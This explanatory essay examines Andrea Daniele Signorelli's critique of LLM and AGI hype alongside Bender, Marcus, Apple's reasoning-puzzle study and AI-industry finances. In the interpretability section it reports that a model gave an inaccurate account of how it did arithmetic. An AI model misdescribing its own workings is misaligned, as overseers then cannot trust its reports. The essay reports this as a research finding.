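# Andrea Daniele Signorelli's critique of hype around large language models and AGI

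## Who is Andrea Daniele Signorelli, and what does he write about AI?

Andrea Daniele Signorelli, born in 1982, is an Italian freelance journalist who writes about new technologies and their effects on politics and society. He criticizes the claims that companies and investors make for large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer requests. In an October 2025 article, excerpted in Guerre di Rete's *Il riepilogo del mese* (2025), Signorelli wrote that the hype around AI might turn out to be "una colossale delusione", a colossal disappointment. He had written in *Rivoluzione artificiale* (2017, reissued 2019), five years before ChatGPT, that machines cannot think.

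Signorelli is a reporter and populariser who does not run experiments. The research behind this kind of criticism comes mostly from academics writing in English, especially the linguist Emily Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Signorelli's points are often similar to theirs, though this does not prove that he took them from their work.

### Career and outlets

Andrea Daniele Signorelli writes for outlets including La Stampa, Wired, Domani and Il Tascabile, and published *Technosapiens*, a book about how human beings are turning into machines, in 2021, according to his contributor note in the architecture magazine Domus (*Signorelli Andrea Daniele*). His International Journalism Festival speaker page (*Andrea Daniele Signorelli*) also lists la Repubblica.

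These outlets have different readers. Wired Italia is the Italian edition of the American technology magazine, and its readers already follow gadgets, start-ups and digital culture. Domani is a national daily newspaper launched in 2020 by the businessman Carlo De Benedetti. People buy it for politics, the economy and investigations, so an article there about ChatGPT reaches readers who may never open a technology magazine. La Stampa and la Repubblica are older and bigger dailies, and Il Tascabile is the online culture magazine of Treccani, the publisher of Italy's national encyclopedia. None of them is a technical journal, so their writers have to explain neural networks without equations to readers who have perhaps ten minutes.

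Guerre di Rete ("Network wars") is smaller and more specialised. The journalist Carola Frediani started it as a newsletter on cybersecurity and digital politics. In *Il mistero dei droni sugli aeroporti*, Frediani (2025) wrote that it had 15,000 subscribers and was free, with no sponsors or advertising. It has since added a non-profit news site, where Signorelli publishes long articles. He also works with Frediani on Digital Conflicts, an English-language newsletter that began in 2024. Guerre di Rete's *Trump tech policy* describes it as mainly a version of the Italian newsletter for international readers.

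Signorelli also has a weekly podcast, "Crash – La chiave per il digitale" ("the key to the digital world"), which had reached 114 episodes by the start of 2025. In *CRASH*, he introduces himself as someone who has spent years covering the risks and potential of digital innovation. On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the new episode asked whether web3, the plan to rebuild the internet on cryptocurrency technology, was a swindle. An episode two weeks later explained why augmented reality had a better future than Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and the 28 December episode covered the collapse of NFTs, the digital ownership certificates whose market had fallen by almost 90%.

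Just before the chatbot boom, Signorelli had covered several technologies that attracted a great deal of money and then disappointed. That probably helps explain why he looks at AI companies' accounts as well as their software. Having watched three bubbles may also bias him towards seeing a fourth. He did not treat every case as closed, though. The description of the NFT episode ends with the question of whether the death of NFTs is really so certain.

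### His work on AI, by date

Signorelli's texts and episodes that bear on language models, on AGI or on the ideas around them include:

- 2017, reissued 2019: *Rivoluzione artificiale* ("Artificial revolution"), a book on how AI works and what it may do to ethics, security and jobs.
- 21 December 2022: "L'arte dell'intelligenza artificiale", a Crash episode on whether an algorithm can be an artist, and who counts as the author of an image that a deep learning system designs.
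- 13 November 2024: "Gli algoritmi e la fine del libero arbitrio", a Crash episode in which he argues that people who hand more and more responsibility to predictive algorithms give up some of their power to determine the future.
- 25 December 2024: a repeat of his Crash episode on Nick Land, the philosopher who foresaw an uncontrolled fusion of humans and technology and the triumph of AI.
- 2025: *Simulacri digitali* ("Digital simulacra"), a book on how marketing, storytelling and finance shape what people expect of technology.
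- October 2025: "La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale sta per scoppiare" ("The AI bubble is about to burst"), the Guerre di Rete article on the finances of AI companies.
- April 2026: "Che cosa fa l'intelligenza artificiale in guerra" ("What AI does in war"), also for Guerre di Rete, on the military use of language models and how they differ from predictive systems.

Signorelli's criticism in the war article has little to do with share prices. The article's main example is Maven, software from the American company Palantir that gathers military data on a map. In the passage reprinted in Guerre di Rete's *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026), he argues that once speed becomes the overriding aim, the human being is almost in the machine's way. A system meant to support decisions may then end up making them, while soldiers and officers merely sign off. He thinks language models make this worse,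 and he quotes someone else's explanation that users of Maven's map have to inspect and interpret the data themselves, whereas a generative model's results are easier to obtain and harder to verify.

An army could run into this problem with a very good model, because officers have even less reason to check answers that are right nineteen times out of twenty. Signorelli's criticism therefore goes beyond the claim that AI does not work, and some of it would still apply if the technology improved a great deal.

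### What he thought before ChatGPT

*Rivoluzione artificiale* opens with the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 question of whether machines can think. Signorelli answers that they still can't, but that people can feed machines so much data that they find connections in it. Facebook's software suggested names for the faces in a group photo because it had analysed years of earlier photos and the profiles of the user's friends. Gmail caught spam in a similar way.

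Signorelli considers the term "artificial intelligence" misleading because it makes people imagine machines that reason, know a subject and are aware of what they are doing. A program may learn to spot cats in photographs without knowing what a cat is. He writes that the computer that beat Go champion Lee Sedol had no idea what it was doing, and he says the same of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Such programs relate data to other data, or calculate which move has the best chance of success.

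In the same chapter, he still expected a great deal from AI. The text assistants of 2017 needed human operators to step in when a request got complicated, and none could organise a whole holiday, but he thought it "only a matter of time" before bots learned to answer in a simple, colloquial and coherent way, which was a good forecast. He also expected software to take over skilled professional work and said it was vain to hope to stop or even slow this. He suggested that society might have to stop organising itself around jobs, perhaps with the help of a universal income.

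Signorelli even writes that programs are coming ever closer to human-like reasoning, about a page before he repeats that they are unable to think. These claims may not contradict each other. His examples of the cat and of Go suggest that by "thinking" he means being aware of what one is doing, and a machine could get better at every human task without that awareness. But if thinking requires awareness, then "machines do not think" implies almost nothing about what machines will be able to do, and no performance could count against it. Anyone who takes the sentence as a forecast of weak AI is misreading it, because the rest of the chapter contradicts that forecast.

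The book's best material on hype is historical. In 1958 the New York Times reported on the Perceptron, an "electronic brain" created by Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It reportedly taught itself and would, within a year, perceive and identify its surroundings without human training or control. One day it was supposed to become conscious and travel to other planets.

Most AI researchers in Rosenblatt's time favoured what Signorelli calls the "creationist" approach, better known as symbolic AI, in which people write down all the rules a machine needs. To translate from Italian into English, for example, they would supply the grammar and vocabulary of both languages. This worked where the rules were clear, as in mathematics or chess, but failed badly at translation, which has many exceptions and depends on context. Rosenblatt was among a minority who wanted machines to find patterns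 in data for themselves, which Signorelli calls the "evolutionist" approach. They built on a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a simple network of artificial neurons could carry out basic logical functions.

The Perceptron followed the second path. It had 400 light detectors wired to imitate eight neurons. Each neuron combined some of the detectors' signals and output a 1 or a 0, and together these digits described what the machine had "seen". The first results were terrible. Rosenblatt then trained it on examples with known answers, strengthening the connections that led to right answers and weakening those that led to wrong ones, until it could tell a triangle from a square.

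The US Navy paid for the project, and Signorelli suspects that Rosenblatt exaggerated in order to secure the money. At the unveiling in 1958, he writes, the prototype weighed five tonnes, filled a room and could only tell right from left. (The five-tonne machine was in fact an ordinary IBM computer running a simulation; the purpose-built hardware came later.)

The Perceptron story has all the elements of Signorelli's later criticism: a real but modest result, a sponsor with money, an inventor with a reason to overpromise, and a newspaper that repeated the promise. But it also supports the other side. Signorelli himself says that the neural networks of his own day work on the same basic principle as the Perceptron, only with millions of simulated neurons, and that nearly sixty years later they had fulfilled some of the 1958 promises. Rosenblatt was badly wrong about the date, but he was right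 about the method when most experts of his time were wrong.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model learns by a similar loop of guessing, checking and adjusting, with text in place of triangles. Given the unfinished sentence "I heard scratching at the door, so I let in", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network passes these through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "cat" 55%, "dog" 40% and "lawyer" a tiny fraction of 1% (the figures are invented). The program picks one of the likely tokens, often partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. It then adds that token to the sentence and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, which means a 300-word reply takes several hundred rounds.

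The probabilities come from training. The network gets a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It then receives a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If that token was "cat" and the network gave it 55%, the penalty is about 0.6; at 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The largest models have many billions of parameters and repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the examples as Rosenblatt did, because the text already contains the right answer.

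At this stage the model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more, as in a list of exam problems. Further training on example conversations and graded answers makes it behave like an assistant. Developers train newer reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, again one token at a time.

The sceptical blog post *all chickens of ais are coming home to roost* (2025) treats language models' fluency as a kind of illusion. It argues that a model encodes statistics about plausible continuations, and that people project their own meaning onto the output because their brains find meaning even in arbitrary patterns. On this view, a model can be skilled with the words that describe the world without being competent about the world, which applies Signorelli's point about the cat photographs to language. Still, a system that gives "cat" a 55% probability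 and reliably ranks it above "lawyer" has learned something about doors and scratching, or at least about how people write about them, and researchers disagree about what it has learned.

### AGI and hype

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but the definition isn't settled. As Carobene (2020) explains, some people use AGI as another name for superintelligence, which the mathematician Irving Good described in 1965 as a machine that surpasses everything even the cleverest human can do. Others use the term only for AI that equals human abilities without exceeding them. Someone who announces that AGI is two years away could therefore mean a machine that matches an ordinary office worker or one that outdoes every scientist alive. In his book, Signorelli raises both possibilities without using the acronym when he wonders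 whether programs that perform a single task could develop into intelligences able to compete with people in every respect and perhaps one day surpass them.

Hype is talk that goes further than the evidence and brings in money, users or influence. In LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype* (2026), the philosopher Cristóbal Garibay-Petersen and two colleagues argue that public discussion of AI has gone beyond what the technical specifications justify, and that this leaves citizens less room to discuss and control the technology. Critics have in mind statements like this one from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quoted in Perry World House's hostile essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

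A claim is hype if the person making it lacks good evidence for it, even if it later comes true. In 1958, Rosenblatt had no good grounds for saying that his machine would soon recognise people, but Facebook's software was doing so by the time Signorelli wrote his book.

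## Do language models understand and reason?

In his 2017 book, Signorelli argued that a program can learn to spot cats without knowing what a cat is. His case about machine minds depends on awareness, which nobody knows how to measure. The October 2025 article excerpted by Guerre di Rete makes a different complaint, that nobody knew how "ChatGPT e i suoi compagni" (ChatGPT and its companions) could become a sustainable business.

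Bender and Marcus make claims that are easier to test. Bender argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however fluent it gets. Marcus argues that neural networks on their own will keep failing at certain kinds of reasoning. The first edition of Signorelli's book predates the papers in which they made these arguments about modern systems, so he can't have taken the point from those papers.

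### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, set out the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is natural language understanding). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

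The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it gets by with the kind of praise B used to give. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has never encountered sticks or bears, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to offer.

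Bender and Koller formally define meaning as a relation M between E, the expressions of a language, and I, the things speakers may intend to convey. M is a set of pairs (e, i), and to understand an expression e is to recover the intention i behind it. The intention concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a real window open. A model trained only on text is given expressions without the intentions behind them. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text can reveal which intentions belong to which expressions, so the model cannot learn M and does not understand. In slides for a lecture to doctors, Bender compares this with how babies learn a language. They do not learn one from television or radio alone, because they need interaction.

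In 2020 Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got useless replies. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears. If the octopus story was meant to predict what text-trained systems could not do, it was a bad prediction. Bender can answer that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas the web contains thousands of pages on bear attacks, and that the chatbot's text becomes advice only when A reads and understands it. With that answer she can keep her argument about meaning, but she can no longer rely on the bear test, which made the story persuasive.

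### What researchers find inside the models

The argument's weak point is its inference that a model cannot learn anything about what the text describes because it never sees an i. People mostly write about the world, so patterns in their writing contain information about it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. From these lists alone, the model built something that worked like a board. A second small network could use the model's internal activity to identify which squares were black, white or empty. When the researchers altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

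Anthropic did similar work on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. Its researchers built a substitute network whose parts mostly match recognisable concepts, and used it to trace how the model reached its answers. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated a group of features representing Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with the features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A system that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would have had no intermediate step to replace. Geopop's *In che lingua "pensa" l'intelligenza artificiale?* (2025) also reports Anthropic's finding that the model forms an abstract representation of a concept that does not depend on any single language, such as English or Italian.

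Anthropic has since tried another method, described by a contributor to the Italian mailing-list thread *Una visione realistica dell’Intelligenza Artificiale*. One model describes a network's internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably captured something real. In a test on a rhyming poem, the method showed that the network selected a rhyme word well before it reached the end of the line. The network evidently processes more than the next token, even though it outputs one token at a time.

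In the 2025 study, the model also gave a wrong account of its own arithmetic. When asked to add 36 and 59, it ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, which is how people write about addition but not what it had done. Anthropic's tools satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the Dallas example may not be typical.

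These experiments don't refute Bender's definition. The Texas features connect to "Austin" and "Dallas", but nothing in the experiment links them to the actual place. An Italian who has never left Europe also learned much of what they know about Texas from text, but they can relate it to cities, heat and cattle they have encountered elsewhere. A text-only model has nothing comparable. The disagreement is over whether this makes understanding impossible or only more limited, and the experiments can't settle it because it is partly about how to use the word "understanding".

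### The parrot and Bender's clarification

The phrase that made Bender famous comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as joining sequences of words from its training data according to probability, without reference to meaning. In lecture slides also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits the work to seven people, including the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The published paper lists only four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", because Google had told its employees to remove theirs.

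Most of the paper is about the problems with making models bigger, namely the energy they use and training text too vast for anyone to document. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and in a survey the paper cites, 67% of American Reddit users were men. The paper also warns about errors that read fluently. Facebook's translation software once turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, with no sign of a mistake in the text, and Israeli police arrested him.

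By May 2026 Bender had published a clarification, and Italians argued over what it conceded. The journalist Alberto Puliafito (2026) lists the points he found important in *Pappagalli stocastici*, a Facebook post that a reader copied to the mailing list of the Nexa research centre in Turin. Bender now calls "stochastic parrots" a metaphor and not an empirical hypothesis, and does not want people to use it as an insult to the technology. She also accepts that models linking text to images arguably meet her 2020 definition of understanding, "albeit in an extremely thin way". Puliafito calls this "una retromarcia bella grossa" (a pretty big U-turn), because until at least 2024 Bender had denied that models understood by that definition.

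He is half right. The definition has not changed, and the 2020 argument covered only systems trained on form alone, which excludes models that learn to match words with pictures. But the leading chatbots have accepted images since 2023, and many people kept calling them parrots. The argument now covers far fewer of the systems people use. If the parrot is a metaphor, no experiment can refute it, but people also can't cite it as a finding about what models lack. Puliafito doesn't reject the rest of Bender's work, and he thinks her criticism of power within the AI industry was the most useful part from the start.

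Others in Italy have also moved away from the parrot label. Walter Quattrociocchi (2026), a computer scientist at Rome's Sapienza University, wrote in response to Bender that language models are far more sophisticated than the caricature drawn by both enthusiasts and detractors. He credits them with stable internal structures and "forms of statistical planning". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Una macchina può pensare?* (2026) argues that the simple parrot label does not capture how grammar, meaning and context constrain each token.

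On the Nexa list, Giacomo Tesio took a harder line, arguing that a language model is a lossy compressed archive of its training text, like a blurry photocopy, and that its answers are approximate decompressions. The computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi called this simplistic and said that many results could not come from reorganising information already in the data. Tesio challenged him to produce a couple of reproducible examples. But Tesio's definition of "data" includes the program, the trained network, its initial state and every input, even random ones. Everything any computer does follows from those things, so by that standard a chess program also only reorganises its data, and no result, however new, could count as a counterexample.

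### Marcus and the limits of pattern-matching

Marcus's criticism is a prediction about how models behave, so test results can count against it. He made the core argument before today's chatbots existed, in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), where he described training a simple network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person shown 0110 → 0110 and 1010 → 1010 would guess that 1111 goes to 1111. The network gave 1110, because its training included no numbers ending in 1 and it had not learned the general rule of copying the input. Marcus concluded that such networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on cases outside that range.

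*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) applied this to the systems then making headlines and listed ten problems, including the need for huge amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations, difficulty in telling causes from correlations, and answers that engineers could not fully trust. One of Marcus's examples was a program that had mastered the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. It seemed to have learned patterns on the screen rather than the general concept of a paddle. Marcus did not want to abandon deep learning, which he saw as one tool among several.

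In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), Marcus turned to scaling, which means improving models by adding data, computing power and parameters. Larger models had become steadily better at predicting the next word, but Marcus argued that this was not comprehension and that the trend was not guaranteed to continue. He proposed neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A network asked to multiply 347 by 892 might produce a number that looks about right, whereas a symbolic program applies the rules of multiplication and gets 309,524 every time. Marcus also pointed to a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one.

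ChatGPT came out eight months after the essay and GPT-4 a year after it, so progress continued past the point where the essay's title placed a wall. The case for symbols has held up better, since chatbots now routinely write and run a short program when they need exact arithmetic. Vetere (2026), in *Confessioni neurosimboliche di un modello linguistico*, describes a conversation with Claude Opus 5.5 about a problem in deductive logic. The conclusion was that a model must be able to get outside its own opaque workings before it can offer formal guarantees that its deductions are correct. This is sound engineering advice, but the addition experiment suggests that a model's remarks about its own inner workings are poor evidence for that advice.

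### Apple's puzzles

Six Apple researchers ran the best-known test of these limits in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Models may have seen the answers to standard maths problems during training, so the researchers used four puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 127 for seven, and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacks of blocks, and pairs of people crossing a river in a small boat. A simulator checked every move.

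The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

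Marcus called the paper a possible knockout blow. He pointed out that Claude scored below 80% with seven disks and almost nothing with eight, on a puzzle that AI programs had solved in the 1950s.

Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He listed the Claude model as his co-author and later said that the piece had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of his objections are good. First, the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, and Apple had marked models wrong for failing to find one. Second, models that did badly at writing out every Hanoi move could still give the method when Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, even for fifteen disks, which needs 32,767 moves.

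Lawsen also blamed the answer-length limit, but that limit was too high to explain the collapse. A move takes perhaps eight to ten tokens, so ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. The limit would start to matter at around thirteen disks, and the collapse came long before that.

Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes n moves with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At p = 0.999, it would solve seven disks 88% of the time and ten disks only 36% of the time, even if its reasoning didn't suddenly fail. But this doesn't fit the numbers Marcus quoted. A model that succeeds 80% of the time over 127 moves should succeed about 64% of the time over the 255 moves that eight disks require, and Claude almost never did. Lawsen noticed that models sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued,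 as a person writing out 255 moves by hand might well do. This would explain both the sudden drop and the shorter reasoning.

The river puzzle is better evidence for Marcus's view. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in a solvable river puzzle that needs only eleven. The web has many Hanoi solutions and far fewer for that version of the river crossing. This looks a lot like the 2001 binary-number example, with good performance near the training data and poor performance away from it.

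### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Networks that only do well near their training data should not be able to settle such a problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*, along with OpenAI's proof of L = BPL, which means randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory.

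The conjecture concerns problems like colouring a map of towns, where each town gets one of k colours and each road has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find. We choose a colour for one town and follow the roads to work out the others, starting again with a different colour if we reach a contradiction. On a connected map, this takes at most k attempts.

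Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes intractable once a few rules conflict. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small numbers ε and δ, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a map where some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than δ. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. An algorithm from the 1990s splits a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is always at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

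Proving this requires a construction that turns problems already known to be hard into maps of this kind. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI proof uses a completely new construction, so the proof was not in the training data to be retrieved. Fluent writing did not fool anybody either, because Lean checks a proof's logic and not its style. The claim that language models cannot reason their way to new results is false.

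Marcus can still defend part of his position. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports him saying that LLMs are useful but probably never will deliver the revolution their developers promised. He could call a neural network paired with Lean a neurosymbolic system, and in a sense it is one. But Lean can only reject bad constructions, so the network still has to invent a good one, which he had expected networks to be bad at. His complaint about reliability holds up better. A brilliant proof is no evidence that a model can reliably run a company's payroll, because a mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard a thousand failed attempts, while payroll has to be right every month.

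The proof weakens Bender's argument much less, since a system could in principle find it without linking any words to coconuts or bears. Still, developers now train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly or a correct sum. Whether the code runs is a fact about something other than text. If matching words to pictures counts as a very thin kind of understanding, learning from these checks seems to count as at least some understanding too.

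Some academics go much further. *Intelligenza umana e LLM* (Vannacci, 2026) describes a February 2026 comment in *Nature* in which four researchers at the University of California, San Diego argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, partly because it solves new mathematical problems. Vannacci replied in a letter to *Nature* that human minds and language models are not directly comparable systems. The Unique Games proof, eight months later, made the researchers' evidence much stronger. But it doesn't affect Vannacci's objection to the comparison itself, or the question of whether a program that finds cats in photographs is aware of them.

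## Is AGI close, and who gains from saying so?

Signorelli's October 2025 article, "The AI bubble is about to burst", is about the AI industry's finances. Even a model that proves a famous conjecture can lose its owner a great deal of money. Signorelli argues that AI start-ups burn cash without making a profit, trillions in investment have not paid off, the financing is opaque, and nobody knows what a sustainable business model for ChatGPT would look like.

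The headline is bolder than the article. Signorelli writes that "per il momento" (for the moment) the money spent on LLMs has produced no economic results worth noting, and that the hype might end in disappointment. Guerre di Rete added a question mark when it reused the headline for its monthly newsletter. So it makes sense to check the four complaints against companies' accounts, and the headline against share prices.

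### Losses and investment

OpenAI's results bear out the first complaint. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Investors often accept such losses from a fast-growing company, so the growth matters as much as the loss. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

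The Signal's *Una maxi bolla pronta a esplodere in Borsa* (2026) put annual spending on data centres and AI chips at $250 billion, nearly seven times the $37 billion in revenue. That comparison is a bit unfair, because a data centre earns money for more than one year. If the equipment lasts five years, the yearly cost is $50 billion, which is still more than the revenue, even before electricity and staff. Both revenue and spending have since grown a lot.

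AI companies' customers were also getting poor results when Signorelli was writing. L'Indipendente's *L'economia dell'IA per adesso è molto diversa da come viene solitamente raccontata* (2025) cites an estimate by MIT researchers that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI had fallen short, and suggests that many firms were buying AI mainly because they feared a competitor would use it first. The estimate is from August 2025 and concerns much weaker models than today's. OpenAI's customers now pay it almost three times as much, so presumably more of them have found a use for its products, though fear of competitors could also explain some of the increase.

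Since the article, the way companies pay for AI has changed in the direction Signorelli feared. Invezz's *What keeps the AI bubble from bursting* made the usual argument that the leading AI companies, unlike those of the dot-com era, fund their spending mostly from cash flow. It included OpenAI among them, but OpenAI's losses are too large for that to be true. The argument was fair for Microsoft or Google, but is becoming less so. Giacché and Tonoletti (2026), in *IA*, report that the five biggest cloud companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Goldman Sachs expects $250 billion in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027. A growing number of analysts think these companies' combined free cash flow, the money left over after investment, will turn negative in 2026 and stay negative until 2028.

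Giacché and Tonoletti work for Banca del Fucino, a bank in Rome. The left-wing site Contropiano republished their article with an introduction. In it, the site recalled an analysis of AI finance, very probably Signorelli's, that it had shared with Guerre di Rete almost a year earlier.

### How circular financing works

The third complaint, about opaque financing, fits an arrangement in which a supplier gives a customer the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab. The lab pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for computing power. The cloud company spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's chips, which cost $2 billion to make.

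The chip maker can now report $8 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit, and the cloud company $10 billion in sales. If the public paid the lab $1 billion for its chatbot that year, the three companies have total sales of $19 billion, but only $1 billion of that came from outside the group. If investors value the chip maker at 30 times its profit, the deal has also added $180 billion to its market value.

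The chip maker paid $10 billion for the shares and $2 billion to make the chips, and got $8 billion back, so it now has $4 billion less in cash and a stake in the lab. That stake is a good investment if the lab eventually earns a lot from the public. If the lab fails, the chip maker has given away chips that cost $2 billion to make and lost another $2 billion.

According to Giacché and Tonoletti, OpenAI buys computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia in turn invests in its customers or guarantees their debts. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays its bills. But OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI slumped, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips.

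These arrangements make sales figures a poor guide to how much the public wants the product, but none of them is fraud. Car makers have lent people money to buy cars for a century. The revenue figures are also "opaque". In September 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) explained that someone had adjusted the number upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

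### A business model with cheap competitors

Signorelli's fourth complaint needs rewording after a year in which OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled. People clearly will pay for ChatGPT, but they may never pay more than it costs to develop and run. The best evidence for his side comes from Giacché and Tonoletti, who report that Chinese models recently accounted for more than half of the text processed through OpenRouter, up from a negligible share in January 2025. OpenRouter is a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Western firms such as Airbnb and Siemens seem to prefer the cheaper Chinese models for all but the hardest tasks. The two analysts acknowledge that this does not give China the largest share of the world market for AI, but they expect AI to follow the usual course of a new technology, in which competition pushes the price down until every business has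 it and nobody earns much from selling it.

This would hurt OpenAI's investors and greatly benefit Airbnb. It is also hard to reconcile with Signorelli's "colossal disappointment", since prices are falling because several companies can now build a good model.

### Has the bubble burst?

Others shared Signorelli's skepticism in autumn 2025. Fortune Italia's *La bolla dell'AI sta per scoppiare* (2025), published in November with almost the same headline as his article, reported that Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, had bet that shares in Nvidia and Palantir would fall. The market valued Palantir at $450 billion, about a hundred times its revenue.

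AI shares did fall a year later. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, dropped 5.5% on 5 November to 24,315, about 12% below its October record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors worried about financing and returns on AI spending, as Signorelli had. They also wondered whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres.

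The index closed at 24,187 on 4 December, compared with about 23,700 at the end of October 2025, the month of Signorelli's article. Readers who sold because of the headline would have missed a long rise and then a sharp fall that brought the market roughly back to where it was when they sold. When the dot-com bubble burst, the same index lost more than three quarters of its value. The present fall may turn into something similar, but the claim that the bubble was "about to burst" has so far been wrong for over a year.

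### Selling the future

In the invented example, the $180 billion came from what investors believed about the chip maker's future profits. Signorelli (2025) writes about such beliefs in *Simulacri digitali*. According to the publisher's summary, he argues that the story people tell about technology may now shape the present more than the technology does, and that the story is "truccato" (rigged). In his account, Silicon Valley uses marketing, storytelling and finance to create an illusion of the future, which then helps it change the real world for political, economic and speculative ends. He made a narrower version of this argument in his 2022 podcast episode on web3. Web3's promoters promised to take economic power away from the technology giants, but Signorelli thought it more likely that web3 would turn another part of online life into a financial product, to the benefit of "i soliti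 noti" (the usual few).

AGI suits this kind of selling because the potential payoff is so large. Suppose investors believe a company would be worth $20 trillion if it built AGI (another invented figure). Each percentage point of probability then adds $200 billion to the company's value, so its chief executive can add $1 trillion without selling anything, by persuading investors that the chance is 10% instead of 5%.

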